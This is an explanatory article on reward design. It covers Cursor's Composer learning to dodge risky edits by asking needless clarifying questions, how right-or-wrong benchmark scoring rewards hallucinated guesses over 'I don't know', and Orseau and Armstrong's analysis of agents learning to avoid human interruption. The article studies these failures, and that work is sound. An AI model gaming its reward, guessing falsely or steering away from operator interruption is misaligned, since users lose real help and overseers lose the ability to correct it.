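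In this example, giving broken calls the same −1 as failed attempts would stop broken calls from becoming more common, but it wouldn't make them rarer on average. They would become rarer only if genuine attempts sometimes succeeded or if broken calls were penalized more than ordinary failures. However, a call can also fail because of a fault in the tool, and the heavier penalty would then punish the model for a correct action.

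In the second case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made to users' code. The model learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor wanted it to ask when a request was ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward function, the model never regained an incentive to edit. Without a fix, the rate of edits would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward function, but doesn't say how.

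Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with in live training than in simulation, because real users want to get things done. That may be true of a model that plainly fails to help, but a clarifying question can seem helpful.

Cursor's test results don't show whether the avoidance has stopped. In a comparative test with users, live training of Composer 1.5 increased the measure of edits that stayed in the code by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied replies by 3.13%. A model that attempted only safe edits might also do better on these measures, depending on how Cursor calculated them. The share of requests that ended in a completed task would be more informative.

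### How much not trying should cost

Broken tool calls, needless questions and the answer "I don't know" all let a model avoid attempting a task. Suppose a success earns 1 point, a failure earns $-f$ and not trying earns $s$. If the chance of success is $p$, trying is better on average when

$$p - (1-p)f > s, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{s+f}{1+f}.$$

| Scoring | Failure | Not trying | Trying pays when the chance of success exceeds |
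|---|---|---|---|
| Failures cost a point, and not trying costs nothing | −1 | 0 | 50% |
| Not trying costs as much as a failure | −1 | −1 | 0% |
| Not trying has a small cost | −1 | −0.2 | 40% |
| An ordinary right-or-wrong test | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| A test with a heavy penalty for errors | −3 | 0 | 75% |

The fix for broken calls would therefore work poorly for clarifying questions. If a question were penalized as heavily as a failed edit, Composer would earn the most reward by editing the code, however unclear the request was. A small penalty for each question would discourage needless ones, but Cursor would have to set its size according to how much harm a bad edit does.

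Most tests of language models give "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this helps explain why models hallucinate, stating plausible falsehoods instead of answering "I don't know". They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. A random date has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right. If a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, even that guess scores higher on average than "I don't know".

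For example, suppose two models can each reliably answer 70 of 100 questions. The first answers "I don't know" to the other 30, while the second guesses and gets six of them right. A right-or-wrong test gives the first model 70 points and the second 76, even though the second gave 24 false answers. Using the same scoring in training would penalise honesty directly. In a GRPO group of eight answers with two right, "I don't know" gets an advantage of −0.25, the same as a confident false answer.

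Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks. Nine of them graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, used a 1-to-10 rubric, but "I don't know" might still score lower than a fair answer that contained a hallucination. They argue that adding a few hallucination tests would therefore change little as long as the main tests reward guessing.

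Their remedy is to state a confidence target $t$ in the question and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for an error. Answering then has an average score of

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is above zero only when $p > t$. A target of 50% gives a penalty of 1, 75% gives 3 and 90% gives 9. (The paper prints 2 for the 75% target, but its own formula gives 3.) With a penalty of 3, the model that admits ignorance keeps its 70 points, while the one that guesses drops to 76 − 72 = 4.

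Stating the target matters because people want different levels of caution in different situations. A model given the target can adjust its behaviour, so one model could be best at every level of caution. If the test doesn't state the penalty, a model has to use a single level of caution, and whether that level is right depends on the unstated penalty.

The remedy's heavy penalties magnify marking errors. With a target of 90%, if the verifier rejects 10% of correct answers, a model that is always right scores an average of 0.9 − 0.1 × 9 = 0, the same as a model that always says "I don't know". In training, a heavy penalty could also teach a weak model to stop answering before it has learned to answer well, which would leave few correct answers to reward.

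The remedy also requires models to roughly estimate how likely they are to be right. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that larger models do this reasonably well on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. Open-ended questions may be harder. A response can also hedge or leave out a doubtful detail without refusing to answer, and a score for right, wrong and "I don't know" doesn't capture this.

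Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing is the best strategy under right-or-wrong scoring, but they don't report an experiment in which a model trained with confidence targets hallucinated less. They also argue that a model's first stage of training, on a large body of text, already produces errors about facts with no pattern to learn, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* lists two further explanations. One is a mathematical argument that no language model can avoid hallucination on every input, and the other is that people reward answers that agree with them. Better scoring would reduce the incentive to guess, but these other causes would remain.

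### When a person interrupts the learner

Interruptions can act as a penalty even if nobody intends them to. Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a human has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so the robot gets no reward for the trip. If the robot treats these interruptions as part of the task, a trip is worth only 0.5 on average (ignoring the time it takes), so the robot learns to stay indoors even though the designer wanted it to fetch the boxes.

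A smaller example in the paper shows how this depends on the learning algorithm. An agent in state 1 can earn 0.9 by staying there or 1 by moving to state 2. In state 2 it can earn 1 again, unless an operator interrupts and forces it to take an action that earns 0. The discount factor is 0.5. Without interruptions, moving to state 2 is the best policy because it is worth 2, while always staying in state 1 is worth 1.8. If the operator interrupts at least half the time in state 2, moving there is worth at most 1.75, so staying is better.

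Two common algorithms, Sarsa and Q-learning, estimate action values in almost the same way. After each step, they move the value of the action just taken towards one of these targets:

$$\text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s',a') \qquad\qquad \text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_a Q(s',a)$$

Sarsa computes its target from the action $a'$ that the agent took next, even if an operator forced it. In state 2, the free choice is worth 2 and the forced one at most 1. If half the actions there are forced, the average target for moving to state 2 is at most 1 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75. A Sarsa agent therefore learns to stay in state 1, where nobody interrupts it. Q-learning computes its target from the best available action, whether or not the agent took it. The target for moving is then 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, so a Q-learning agent still learns to move.

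An on-policy agent learns the value of what it actually does, interruptions included, but an off-policy agent can learn the value of one policy while following another. Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if it eventually acts as though nobody would ever interrupt it again. They proved that Q-learning, which is off-policy, is safely interruptible and that Sarsa, which is on-policy, is not. They also showed that Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if each update uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the one the operator imposed.

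The proof assumes that the agent keeps trying every action in every state. An operator who always interrupts in the same place would prevent this, so the probability of an interruption must stay below 1, although it can slowly approach 1. The program must also treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own actions. If the warehouse robot's records instead showed that going outside tends to lead back indoors with no reward, Q-learning too would learn to avoid going outside.

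Q-learning also offers no protection if the interruption itself carries a penalty, because the penalty is then part of $r$. RLIF uses such penalties to learn from takeovers, whereas a safely interruptible robot doesn't learn from interruptions. If a person stops it at every kerb, it will keep heading for the kerb unless its ordinary reward discourages this. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designer has specified the right reward, so the robot has nothing to learn from interruptions. If the reward is imperfect, a person may have to keep interrupting the robot for the same reason indefinitely.

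*Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* gives an example in which deleting every attempt that includes an interruption distorts what the agent learns. With a discount factor of 0.9, one action is worth 0.30 and another 0.45. The first sometimes leads to a state where an operator always interrupts. After the program deletes those attempts, only the more successful ones remain, so the first action appears to be worth 0.60. The agent switches to it and ends up in the interrupted state more often. Discarding broken tool calls could similarly have made the steps that led up to them look better than they were, by removing many of the attempts in which those steps had gone badly.

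Orseau and Armstrong also extended their result, in a weaker form, to an idealised agent that can learn to act well in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. They offered this agent as a counterexample to the worry that a superintelligent agent would necessarily resist being shut down. But the agent is impossible to build, and its guarantee applies only in the long run, so it may still learn to avoid interruptions in the meantime. They left open whether methods that search directly for a good policy, including the policy-gradient methods that developers use to train language models, can easily be made safe in the same way.
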